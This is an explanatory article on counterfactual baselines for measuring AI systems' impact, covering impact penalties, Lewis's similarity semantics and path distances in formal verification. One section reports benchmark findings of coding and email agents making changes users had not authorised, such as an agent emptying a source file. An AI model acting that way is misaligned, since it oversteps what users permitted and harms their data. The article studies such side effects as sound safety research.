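# Similarity-ordered counterfactual baselines for measuring the causal impact of AI systems

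## What is a counterfactual baseline for an AI system's impact?

A counterfactual baseline is a description of what would have happened if an AI system had not acted as it did. Researchers compare it with what did happen and call the difference the system's impact. People make the same comparison when they blame a storm for a late train, meaning that the train would have come sooner without the storm. With AI systems, most of the difficulty is in deciding what "without the system's action" means.

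A delivery firm schedules a van to reach a shop at 9:00. An AI scheduling assistant reroutes the van to fit in an urgent order across town, and the van reaches the shop at 10:00. How much did the assistant change?

If the assistant had not made this one change, the old timetable would have stood, so the change delayed the shop's delivery by an hour. If the assistant had been offline that morning, a human dispatcher would have seen the urgent order and rescheduled the van slightly better, so that it arrived at 9:45. Compared with her schedule, the assistant delayed the delivery by fifteen minutes. If the firm had never bought the assistant, it could not have planned the route and the shop would have received nothing, so compared with that outcome the late delivery is a benefit.

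These verdicts differ, but they can all be true of the same firm on the same morning because each starts from a different antecedent, the supposition that opens a counterfactual ("if the assistant had been offline..."). We have to specify the supposition before we can say how large the assistant's impact was.

### States, actions and histories

Research on AI impact borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A state describes the whole environment at one moment, including where the van is, what it carries and which orders are waiting. An action is something the system can do at that moment. A history, often called a trajectory in technical papers, is one complete course of events, written as a sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2$ and so on. A policy is the rule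 by which the system chooses its actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a policy as a function from the history so far to probabilities over the next action, which allows for a system that sometimes chooses at random.

A Markov decision process puts these pieces into one model. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. With such a model, one can compute a counterfactual by replacing an action and using the transition probabilities to work out which states could follow and how likely each would be.

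The replacement is usually a no-op, an action that amounts to doing nothing for one time step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Such an action is easy to define in the small grid worlds where they ran their experiments, but Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that "doing nothing" is not so well defined in the real world. The scheduling assistant might do nothing by sending no message or by confirming the existing timetable, and a driver waiting for instructions would treat the two quite differently.

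Marklund and his co-authors avoid the no-op by adding to the model a separate set of transition probabilities for a world in which nobody deploys the agent. People carry on working in that world, so it can include the dispatcher.

### The penalty formula

Suppose a designer wants an agent to do its task while changing little else. The usual method is to subtract an impact penalty from the reward:

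$$\text{total reward} = r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent reached, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between those states as a number, and the scale $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the penalty per unit of deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an early version, $U = u - \mu R$, which subtracts a scaled penalty from a goal. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that the general form covers most proposals and lets a designer examine the baseline, deviation measure and scale separately.

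Changing the baseline can reverse what the agent does, even if the task, the measure and the scale stay the same. As an example with invented numbers, let the urgent order be worth 20 points, let $d$ be the number of minutes between the van's arrival and its arrival in the baseline, and let $\lambda$ be half a point per minute. With the old timetable as baseline, moving the van scores $20 - 0.5 \times 60 = -10$ and leaving it alone scores 0, so an agent that maximises this reward leaves it alone. With the dispatcher's schedule as baseline, moving the van scores $20 - 0.5 \times 15 = 12.5$, and the agent moves it.

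The choice of deviation measure can also cause problems. With the dispatcher's schedule as baseline, leaving the van alone scores $-22.5$, because 9:00 is forty-five minutes away from 9:45 and this $d$ penalizes an early van as much as a late one. A designer who doesn't want to penalize early vans can count only lateness. With the no-van baseline, a deviation in minutes is undefined, so the designer needs another unit, perhaps parcels delivered.

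Lindner and colleagues give a worse case, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that stands idle. Some possible reactions release harmless oxygen and others release poison, so the system has a reason to choose a reaction with a little toxic waste over one with a lot of oxygen. No value of $\lambda$ fixes this, because a high value keeps the plant shut and a low value may let it release the poison. The problem is that $d$ counts the mass of the waste and not its toxicity. Krakovna accepted the general point on AXRP, where she said that an impact measure that doesn't account for human values probably cannot also be useful.

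Krakovna and colleagues use a vase and an omelette to explain what the scale does. An agent crossing a room can spend a few extra seconds walking around a vase, but no agent can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible. A well-chosen scale makes the penalty larger than the small gain from the shortcut and smaller than the large gain from the omelette. In the van example, the threshold is one third of a point per minute. Below it, the assistant moves the van even with the old timetable as baseline. In practice, designers do not know their threshold in advance. They commonly start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and his co-authors warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

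### Looking back and looking ahead

The formula can be applied before or after an action. An agent choosing its next action has to predict the impact, while an investigator working afterwards has to explain the one history that occurred. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call it counterfactual reasoning to compare a past event with its absence, and causal reasoning to do the same for a future event.

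The same action can have a different impact when judged in hindsight than when forecast beforehand. Suppose the shopkeeper, stuck waiting until ten, misses a train that later crashes. In hindsight, the assistant's change saved her life. But no forecast made at eight that morning would have included the crash, so a penalty computed then would have counted only the late van. Armstrong and Levinstein focus on changes that someone could have predicted beforehand, because almost any action has large consequences if one follows it far enough.

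A forecast, though, averages over possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a dish of sushi that a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating. An agent that takes the sushi away is interfering with the person if they were going to come, while an agent that destroys it has caused a side effect if nobody was. Averaging over both possibilities blurs the distinction between interference and side effects, so she wanted to compare against one specific counterfactual. Her stopgap was to fix the simulator's random seed so that chance events turn out the same way in both runs. She did not find this satisfying, and it is unclear what would replace the seed outside a simulator.

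### Causal and evidential readings

The question "What difference did the assistant make?" can be about what the assistant's action caused (the causal reading) or what someone learns about the world from hearing that the action took place (the evidential reading). People easily confuse the two.

Suppose the assistant moves vans mainly on days of heavy traffic. Vans are late on 60% of the days when it moves them and on 10% of other days, so someone who learns that the assistant moved a van should put the chance of lateness fifty percentage points higher than someone who learns that it didn't. But suppose that 80% of the vans would have been late on those heavy days if the assistant had left the timetable alone. Then the assistant reduced lateness by twenty points. Both figures are correct, but the first is evidential, measuring how much more likely lateness is when the assistant moves a van,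 and the second is causal, measuring the effect of moving it. The firm's records contain the 60% and the 10%, but someone has to estimate the 80%.

Armstrong and Levinstein base their measure on the evidential reading. They write $X$ for the event that the AI is turned on, and compare the probabilities of future worlds given $X$ with their probabilities given not-$X$. In a footnote, they say that a counterfactual supposition may be better if one is interested in the causal consequences of $X$, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

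Their set-up narrows the gap between the readings, though they introduce it to ensure that "off" has a probability above zero. The signal that starts the AI runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Chance then decides whether the AI comes on, regardless of the traffic, much as a coin toss decides who gets the drug in a clinical trial. Some leakage remains. They point out that people who expected the AI to start and saw it fail would probably doubt their probability estimates and try again, so the "off" world would include their second attempt.

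### Why anyone wants such a measure

The original motive for using a baseline was to avoid side effects that nobody thought to list. A designer can usually specify the task, but listing everything the agent should leave alone is far harder because the list has to cover the whole environment. A penalty for departing from a baseline is a rough substitute for that list.

Current coding agents show why the list is hard to write. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to append one file to another with a script that could run repeatedly without adding the same content twice. One agent did this by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. Across the benchmark, agents completed 95% of tasks correctly but only 37% without triggering the harm that the evaluators were testing for. The 37% figure does not estimate everyday risk, because the benchmark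 includes only tasks that some weaker agent had already completed while causing harm. The email, calendar and ticket tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also contain deliberate traps. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. The share was 4.1% on tasks with an unambiguous request.

Neither benchmark uses a counterfactual baseline. In one, a program proposes a harm test for each task, and in the other, each task comes with a list of permitted changes. Both methods work because a person or program has specified in advance what would count as going wrong. Impact penalties are meant to work without that specification.

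A baseline is also needed to assign responsibility. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts to AI systems, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. The shopkeeper was therefore harmed if the alternative was the old timetable, but benefited if it was no van. Lawyers and insurers have to settle on one alternative. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for each consequential action before it acts. The charge is the risk of loss after the action minus the risk of loss after a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract names the default in advance, because an operator who could choose it afterwards would pick the one that made the charge smallest.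 Chen does not claim that the charge is unique. It has a definite value only once the parties have fixed the default and several other ingredients, such as the policy the agent follows afterwards.

Evaluators of deployed systems want to know whether a system makes the world better or worse. Marklund and colleagues use the expected value of the world without the agent as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. In a toy grid with parameters chosen for illustration, that value is about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of it comes from the good condition people had already brought the world into, and 3.7 comes from improvements they would go on to make. An evaluator who used the world's condition on deployment day as the baseline would therefore miss nearly half of the value the agent has to exceed.

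### Where the baseline comes from

For most impact measures, the designer picks a baseline, checks how agents behave under it, and changes it if they behave badly. Later work often reuses a baseline from earlier work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reviews the standard options and adopts one that Krakovna and others had used. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends an established penalty with a more general scoring function and a scale that adjusts itself during use, but neither change concerns where the baseline comes from.

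Stipulating a baseline is legitimate, and Chen's contract depends on it. But if two people stipulate different baselines, they can't determine by stipulation which one describes what would really have happened.

The similarity approach tries to derive the baseline instead. It ranks alternative histories by how closely they resemble the actual one, an idea best known from the philosopher David Lewis, and takes as baseline the closest histories in which the system did not act. Impact-measure papers mostly name their baselines without any such ranking, so applying the idea to them is largely an outside interpretation. The ranking also requires someone to judge which departures from the actual history are smaller. Suppose the assistant had been offline that morning. In one history the van keeps its 9:00 slot, which preserves the timetable but requires the dispatcher to ignore an urgent order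 for once. In another she moves the van, as she usually would, and the timetable changes.

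## How does a similarity ordering settle what would have happened?

It is hard to know which facts about the dispatcher's morning to carry over into the supposition. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains it with a match that nobody struck. If someone had struck it, it would have lit, because the room contained oxygen and the match was dry. We carry those facts over, but not the fact that the match never lit, although that is equally true and logically compatible with striking it. Goodman considered keeping whatever would still hold if the match were struck, but that explains one counterfactual with another.

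In the van example, the competing facts are the old timetable and the dispatcher's habits. A similarity ordering is meant to determine which to keep without relying on a list of facts to hold fixed.

### Truth in the closest histories

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 proposed the same basic test. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the closest histories in which A holds. (Philosophers call a complete history a possible world.) Write $\min(A)$ for the set of closest histories in which A holds. Then

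$$A \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C \ \text{ is true when } \ \min(A) \subseteq C,$$

where the boxed arrow stands for "if... would".

Stalnaker assumes that exactly one history is closest, so any given outcome either would have happened or would not have. Lewis allows ties. Suppose the dispatcher could equally well have sent the van over a bridge, arriving at 9:45, or through a tunnel, arriving at 9:50. On Lewis's view, it is true that the van would have arrived before ten and that it might have arrived at 9:45, but false that it would have arrived at 9:45 and false that it wouldn't have. Kment (2006) states in *Counterfactuals and Explanation* that a "might" counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in at least some of the closest histories. Followers of Stalnaker usually treat "might" as an admission that the speaker doesn't know which "would" counterfactual is true. For someone measuring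 impact, a tie means that the baseline is a set of histories, and the delay the assistant caused is between ten and fifteen minutes.

Lewis also allows for cases with no closest history. Among histories in which the van arrived after ten, one where it was a second late is closer than one where it was a minute late, and any delay can be halved to give a closer history still. His official test therefore requires only that some history with both A and C be closer than every history with A and without C.

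Both versions explain why adding a condition to the antecedent can change what would have happened. If I had struck the match, it would have lit, but if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. The closest histories in which I strike it without oxygen are farther from the actual history than the closest ones in which I simply strike it, and in those farther histories the match does not light.

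A similarity ordering can't supply a baseline until someone specifies which similarities count. For example, it can be right to say that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, or catapults, if it is about his equipment.

### The Nixon objection

Counting every similarity and choosing the history most like ours overall gives the wrong answer in some cases, as Kit Fine showed in a 1975 review of Lewis's book. Consider "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", and suppose that the launch system works and that no such war ever happens. A history in which Nixon presses the button and the signal fails in the wire is much more like ours than one in which the missiles launch. Overall resemblance therefore implies that if Nixon had pressed the button, some fault would have stopped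 the war, even though the launch system works.

The same mistake would ruin an impact measure. Among histories in which the assistant leaves the van alone, the one most like the actual morning might be one where a burst tyre delays the van until ten anyway. Measured against that baseline, the assistant caused no delay. An ordering by overall resemblance would tend to fill the baseline with coincidences that reproduce the system's effects.

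In Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, the reply is that the relevant ordering is not the one behind our offhand judgements of resemblance. It follows four rules, in falling order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread, varied breaches of natural law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time that matches actual history exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local, simple breaches of law.
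4. Give little or no weight to approximate match, even in matters people care about greatly.

Lewis calls an event that violates the laws of the actual history a miracle. He needs miracles because he assumes determinism, under which two histories that obey the same laws are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. If Nixon didn't press the button, a history in which he does must either violate one of those laws or differ from ours at every earlier time.

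Lewis wants the closest history to be one that matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses it, and the missiles fly. The extra firing is a small violation of our laws of nature, and everything afterward follows them. Allowing that one violation lets the whole earlier past match ours exactly.

A history with no breach does better on rule 3. But under determinism it never matches ours exactly, so it does worse on rule 2, which outranks rule 3.

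In Fine's history, a further small breach stops the signal. The future is roughly like ours, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the wire is slightly warmer, a tape has recorded the click, and light from the scene is on its way into space. Because the match is only approximate, it counts for little or nothing under rule 4, and the extra breach counts against this history under rule 3.

A miracle that removed every trace would make the future match ours exactly, a great gain under rule 2, but rule 1 forbids it because it would be a large and varied breach. It would have to wipe a tape, cool a wire, alter a memory and change light waves already in flight, which are different kinds of change in different places.

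That leaves a small, late departure from actual history. An earlier departure would needlessly shorten the period of exact match, and a larger one would violate the laws of nature more than the antecedent requires.

Lewis thinks we should use our knowledge of counterfactuals to find the right ordering, not the reverse. He openly chose his rules to give the result that the missiles would have flown, so the rules can't serve as independent evidence for it. They are useful if they carry over to cases where we are less sure.

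### The rules applied to the van

Lewis did not have AI systems in mind, but his rules can be tried on the van example. The antecedent is that the assistant was offline from six that morning. In the closest histories, everything is exactly as it was until just before six, when a small breach blows a fuse. The dispatcher then sees the urgent order. Her habits and brain state are unchanged, so she moves the van, and it arrives at 9:45. For it to arrive at 9:00, she would have to ignore the order, which would require a second breach. That breach would preserve the timetable but gain no exact match to justify it, so the baseline is the dispatcher's schedule.

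The answer changes if the antecedent is that the assistant did not move the van. The latest small departure is then a glitch in the instant before the assistant sends its instruction. The dispatcher believes the assistant is handling orders and is looking at something else, so the van arrives at 9:00.

The rules turn each antecedent into a baseline, but they don't determine which antecedent to use. If the antecedent is only that the system "did not act", the rules favour a baseline in which the system fails at the last moment, while everyone still expects it to act.

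### The run-up and backtracking

The departure must begin before the antecedent. Lewis imagines a match lying still, a foot from the striking surface, until the moment we suppose it is struck. The match would have to cross that foot instantly. He therefore allows a short transition period, in which the past differs just enough to lead smoothly to the antecedent. In Kment's version of the Nixon case, the president is upstairs and the button is on the floor below, so he first has to take the stairs or the lift. There may be no fact about which he would have taken. His trip may also have effects, and a simple comparison of outcomes would include them in the effect of pressing the button.

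Apart from this run-up, the past is meant to stay as it was. But people sometimes reason from a changed present to a changed past, which Lewis calls backtracking. For example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. Jim is too proud, though, to ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

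Lewis accepts that both conclusions can be true, in different conversations. The backtracking conclusion needs a special context, often marked by the words "would have to have been". Once the conversation moves on, we go back to holding the past fixed. On the standard reading, Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks for help despite the quarrel, but doesn't get it.

The van example allows the same reasoning. The assistant always moves a van when an urgent order comes in, so if it had left this van alone, there would have to have been no urgent order. In that baseline, no customer is waiting across town, so the assistant's impact no longer includes serving her. This is close to the evidential reading, which treats leaving the van alone as a sign of a quiet day. Measuring the causal effect requires an ordering that rules out this reasoning.

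### Coins and lotteries

Lewis knew that his fourth rule was unfinished. Approximate match seemed to matter in some examples but not in others, and he wrote that he would like to know why. The most famous example comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* uses a version in which a machine fires a photon at two slits. A coin lands heads if the photon enters the left slit and tails if it enters the right. The chances are even, and nothing earlier fixes the result. Lucky, who cannot influence the machine, bets on tails, and the coin lands heads. If he had bet on heads, would he have won?

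Most people say yes, but that answer doesn't follow from Lewis's first three rules. If traces of a different bet reach the region around the machine, that region no longer matches the actual world exactly, so a coin that lands heads gives at best an approximate match. Giving rule 4 some weight doesn't settle the question, because a history with heads preserves the result of the toss while a history with tails preserves Lucky's loss, and either fact might have the wider consequences.

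The usual fix is to count a later fact towards similarity only if it is causally independent of the antecedent. The coin toss is independent of Lucky's bet, but his loss is not, so we hold heads fixed and he wins. This fix is awkward for Lewis because he wanted to explain causation through counterfactuals, and his explanation would now be circular.

Loewenstein denies that Lucky would have won. She argues that if we went back to the bet, changed it and let events run again, the photon could enter either slit. She suspects that our confidence comes from everyday processes, in which chance is hardly noticeable. She also challenges the repair with another case. If Lucky had pressed the machine's button himself, surely the coin might have landed tails. Yet the repair seems to keep heads fixed here too, because who presses the button makes no difference to whether the coin lands heads or tails.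 Jonathan Bennett's version avoids this problem by asking whether the outcome would have come about through the same causal chain. Loewenstein finds this ad hoc, though she doesn't claim to have disproved the popular verdict that Lucky would have won.

People who write simulators also have to decide whether unrelated chance events stay the same in the counterfactual run. When Krakovna fixed the random seed, she in effect sided with the majority about Lucky, though a fixed seed keeps chance events the same only if both runs use their random numbers in the same order. On Loewenstein's view, one would draw new random numbers and get a distribution of baselines. Holding unrelated chance events fixed is a sensible stipulation for isolating what an action contributed, whether or not Loewenstein is right about the English sentence.

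Kment gives a harder case against exact match. A sealed box holds three chance devices. Pressing a button sends a signal to device A, which passes it at random to B or C, and whichever receives it picks a winning lottery ticket at random. The signal goes to B, and ticket 17 wins. Only the result ever leaves the box. Almost everyone Kment asked saw no reason to think ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C. But a history in which C also picks 17 breaks no law and matches ours exactly everywhere outside the box for the rest of time, so by rule 2 it should be closer than any history with another winner.

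One reply is to accept Kment's own amendment, that a fact shared by two histories makes them closer if and only if it has the same causal history in both. This explains why ticket 17 might have lost if C had made the draw. It also explains why someone who had turned down ticket 17 would have won by buying it, since buying a ticket doesn't affect the causes of the draw. This reply is better than objecting that Lewis wrote these rules for deterministic laws while the box example requires chance. Lewis later extended the rules to chancy laws by treating remarkable coincidences like large miracles, and ticket 17 winning a fair draw is not remarkable.

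The amendment has few drawbacks for anyone who isn't trying to reduce causation to counterfactuals, and impact measurement doesn't need that reduction. But it requires a designer to know a good deal about causal relationships before ranking any histories, and much of the ranking's appeal was that it would help designers learn what causes what.

### Running the egg backwards

Lewis's four rules don't refer to the order of events in time. He thinks the past stays fixed because departing from a history takes only a small miracle, while rejoining it takes a huge one. Rejoining takes more because events leave many traces and have few sufficient causes.

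Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that rejoining the actual course of events can take as small a change as departing from it. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Elga holds everything after 8:05 fixed and works out the past by running the laws backwards. In reverse, the egg uncooks, and converging vibrations in the pan and the air throw it back up into its shell. This requires extremely precise coordination among the molecules. If a few molecules in the pan are shifted at 8:05, the disturbance spreads to their neighbours as the laws run backwards, until the coordination fails and the egg stays in the pan. In the resulting past, Gretta never cracked the egg.

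This history contains one tiny miracle and matches ours exactly at all times after 8:05. Lewis would object that Gretta's memories and the scraps of shell could not be created without a large miracle. Elga answers that they already exist before 8:05, as false traces of an event that never happened. The rules then give no reason to prefer the ordinary history, in which Gretta puts the egg back in the fridge. They no longer support even the claim that if Gretta had not cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg. Elga expects similar results for milk mixing into coffee and glasses shattering.

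Lewis's defenders have tried to fix his rules. *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011) keeps his approach and adds another criterion of similarity. Barry Loewer instead explains the direction of time through statistical mechanics. *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis* describes his account, which combines laws that work equally well in both directions of time with the assumption that the universe began with low entropy (roughly, high order). The account assigns equal probability to all microscopic states that fit both that beginning and the present large-scale state. Loewer argues that possible histories then form a tree. The low-entropy beginning also counts against pasts like that of Elga's egg, which grow more disordered the further back one goes.

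Lewis considered a simpler answer that works for an impact measure. The counterfactual world matches the actual past until shortly before the antecedent, departs from it only as much as the antecedent requires, and then follows the actual laws. He rejected this as a general theory because it cannot handle suppositions about no particular time, such as kangaroos having no tails, and because it rules out backward influence of the kind found in time-travel stories. Neither drawback matters much when the question is about an action that a scheduling program took at eight in the morning.

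### Baselines without miracles

It is still odd to say that if the assistant had left the van alone, a law of nature would have failed. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, makes this oddity precise by supposing that you had blinked once more while reading a sentence. It seems that the distant past would have been the same, and that the laws would have been the same too. But under determinism, the distant past and the laws together entail exactly how often you blinked. To keep counterfactual reasoning from collapsing, we have to give up the claim about the past, the claim about the laws, or the principle that lets us combine them.

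Dorr keeps the laws that Lewis gives up, and accepts instead that the past would have been different. On this view, an extra blink would have meant tiny differences stretching back to the beginning of the universe. Ordinary reasoning can tolerate such differences. When we say that if John had forgotten breakfast today it would have been his first lapse in months, we assume that he would still have eaten his earlier breakfasts, not that every molecule would have been in the same position.

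Lewis had doubted that such histories exist, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr replies that the best deterministic theories are continuous. Let $F(x, p)$ be the state that follows state $p$ after time $x$, and let $d$ measure the distance between states. For any length of time $t$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, every starting state $p'$ near enough to $p$ satisfies

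$$d\big(F(x, p'),\, F(x, p)\big) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in [0, t].$$

So if the past is finite, a lawful history can stay as close to ours as we like for as long as we like. The growth of small differences then helps Dorr's argument, because histories that have stayed close together until now will scatter widely within the next second, and some of them should contain the extra blink. Dorr does not prove this last step, but supports it with a conjecture from statistical mechanics that the large-scale future is almost independent of the large-scale past, given the present large-scale state.

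The van's baseline looks the same on either theory, because Dorr's history has the same timetable, urgent order and dispatcher as the actual past and differs from it only in ways that no delivery firm would record.

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, rejects both sacrifices and uses a bet to show why. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and never violated. Bet $a$ pays \$10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet $b$ pays \$1 if there is no miracle and \$11 if there is one. You should obviously take $a$. But suppose you also agree with Lewis that choosing otherwise would have taken a miracle. If you are going to take $a$, you believe that $b$ would have paid \$11. If you are going to take $b$, you believe that $a$ would have paid nothing. Causal decision theory, which ranks options by what they would bring about, then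 recommends $b$ either way. A parallel bet on the initial conditions of the universe raises the same problem for Dorr.

Gallow therefore gives up the combining principle. Your choice has no causal influence over the laws or the initial conditions, so it is true that the laws would have held had you chosen differently, and also true that the initial conditions would have been the same. But we may not infer what these two statements jointly entail.

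This handles the bets well. It suits a baseline less well, because no deterministic history can combine a different choice with the same laws and the same initial conditions. If Gallow is right, the true counterfactuals about a system's inaction do not all describe one history. A designer could still evaluate them one at a time, but the penalty formula needs a baseline state, and there may be no single history to take it from.

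### Can many resemblances make one ordering?

The account so far assumes that similarity in law, in exact match and in other respects can be combined into a single ordering. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, Kroedel and Huber doubt that this is possible if each respect only ranks the histories. They apply the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about collective choice, with respects of similarity in place of voters and histories in place of candidates.

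Combining the respects of similarity by majority vote may leave no history closest. Suppose one respect ranks three histories, from closest to farthest, in the order X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and another Z, X, Y. By majority, X is closer than Y, Y is closer than Z, and Z is closer than X. Kroedel and Huber think a reasonable method of combining rankings should meet four conditions. If every respect ranks one history closer than another, the overall ordering must do the same. The overall order of two histories must depend only on how the respects rank those two. The method must work for any combination of rankings. And no respect may be a dictator, meaning one whose ranking always overrides the others. By Arrow's theorem, no method meets all four conditions when there are at least three histories to rank.

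A defender of Lewis can reject the ban on dictators. If Lewis's rules are strict priorities, avoiding large breaches of law always comes first, and each lower rule only breaks ties left by the ones above it. This ordering is consistent and seems tolerable for questions about one action at one time. Kroedel and Huber doubt that it extends to questions about kangaroos without tails, and they think that in general a strong enough difference in other respects can outweigh any single resemblance. One could also question the demand that the method handle every combination of rankings, since some respects depend on others. Kroedel and Huber answer that a single case with independent respects is enough for the problem to return.

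The assumption they would drop is that respects supply nothing more than rankings. Let each respect $i$ give a history $h$ a whole number $r_i(h)$, with 0 for the most similar, and add the numbers up with weights:

$$r(h) = m_1 r_1(h) + \dots + m_n r_n(h) - \text{MIN},$$

where MIN is the lowest total, subtracted so that the closest history scores 0. In their example, a department hires Alice, who has one book and forty articles. Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. If Alice had declined, Brenda would have got the job. Now cut Alice and Brenda to two articles each. If Alice had declined, Charlotte would have got it. The ranking by books and the ranking by articles are the same in both cases, so a method that sees only rankings cannot give both answers. With a weight of 1 per article, any weight from 3 to 39 for a book gives both.

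Michael Morreau objects that many respects of similarity can't be traded off against each other. He asks how much the temperature of a person who resembles you must change to make up for gaining a pound. Kroedel and Huber think this is ordinary vagueness, which still allows rough trade-offs. If someone heavier and much hotter than you gained a kilogram, he would need to cool only a little to resemble you as much as before, but if he gained a hundred, he would need to cool far more.

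Rough trade-offs may still be too imprecise to set a baseline. The department's hiring practice narrows the weight of a book to between 3 and 39. Without Lewis's strict priorities, we have nothing comparable for weighing an intact timetable against a dispatcher acting out of character, and that weighting determines whether the assistant made the shop lose an hour or fifteen minutes. This is easier in a formal system, where we can define the distance between two executions directly.

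## How can the histories of a formal system be ordered by similarity?

In computer science, formal verification means checking whether a program or machine can ever misbehave. Its standard tool, the model checker, searches a mathematical model of the system for an execution that violates a specification of correct behaviour. Engineers call such an execution a counterexample. It can be very long, and it does not show which of its steps caused the failure.

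*Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, by Groce, Chaki and colleagues, adapts Lewis's approach by replacing possible worlds with executions of a computer program. An effect depends on a cause in a given execution if some execution with neither is closer to the given one than every execution with the effect but not the cause. In the paper's example, when we ask whether Larry slipped because Curly dropped a banana peel, we ignore worlds in which Moe drops one instead. Executions are easier to investigate than possible worlds because an engineer can run any of them.

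Their tool looks for the successful run closest to the failing one and shows the engineer where the two differ. One of their test programs should find the smallest and largest of three numbers, but one line overwrites the largest when it should overwrite the smallest. Given 5, 3 and 6, the program reports 5 as the smallest and 3 as the largest, which violates the specification that the smallest must not exceed the largest. Raising the second number to 5 keeps the faulty line from running, and the program succeeds, so comparing the two runs points to that line. Lowering the third number to 3 also makes the program succeed, but it then reports 3 as both the smallest and the largest, although one of the inputs is 5.

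The specification is too weak to exclude that run. Groce and colleagues let the user add assumptions that remove unhelpful executions from the comparison. They regard this as refining the distance, not the specification. Only one of their examples needed an assumption that the tool couldn't supply automatically. Still, they say that only a human can judge whether an explanation is good, so people must still judge which alternatives matter, even when the distance is precise.

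### A definition of cause

*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) applies the same idea to transition systems. A transition system is a set of states with a starting state and a list of permitted moves between states. Each state has a label for whatever the modeller cares about. A path is a history that lists only the states, and it is maximal if it runs forever or ends at a state with no permitted moves out of it.

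Let $\pi$ be the path the system actually took, and let $d$ be a distance between paths. Let $C$ be a set of states, such as those in which an agent has just acted, and let $E$ be the set of states in which the effect has occurred. The actual path visits both. Then $C$ is a counterfactual cause of reaching $E$ on $\pi$ if

1. at least one maximal path avoids $C$, and
2. every closest path that avoids $C$ also avoids $E$.

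In symbols, the second condition is

$$\underset{\rho \text{ avoids } C}{\arg\min}\; d(\pi, \rho) \;\subseteq\; \{\rho : \rho \text{ avoids } E\}.$$

This definition replaces the ranking in the Stalnaker and Lewis test with a number. Without condition 1, a set of states that no path can avoid would count as a cause of everything, since there would be no closest paths to check. Because condition 2 applies to every closest path, $C$ is not a cause if two paths tie for closest and one of them reaches $E$. The definition also covers effects where some set of states is never reached, such as a parcel never arriving.

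The main example is a road system. A motorway runs north past exits A, B and C into a small town, and access roads on the far side of the town lead to another motorway heading east. A driver takes exit B, goes straight through the town and gets stuck in a traffic jam on access road B. Did taking exit B cause her to get stuck?

Each state has the label N, E or S for the direction of travel, and the distance between two routes is the number of positions at which their labels differ. The driver's route is N, N, E, E, E and so on. Leaving at exit A gives N, E, E, E, E, which differs only in the second position, and leaving at exit C gives N, N, N, E, E, which differs only in the third. These are the closest routes that avoid exit B, and neither reaches the jam, so exit B was a cause. A driver can avoid exit B and still reach access road B by driving across the town, but her route differs from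 the actual one in more places. The definition keeps the driver's habit of going straight on, much as Lewis's rules kept the dispatcher's habit of checking for urgent orders.

### Three distances between paths

Parreaux and colleagues study three distances. The prefix distance depends on how long two paths agree before they first differ. If their labels agree for the first $n$ steps, the distance is

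$$d_{\text{pref}}(\pi, \rho) = 2^{-n},$$

so a later departure gives a smaller distance, and nothing after the departure counts. The Hamming distance, which the motorway example uses, counts the positions at which the labels differ. For paths of unequal length, it can be extended by adding the difference in length. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of labels into the other.

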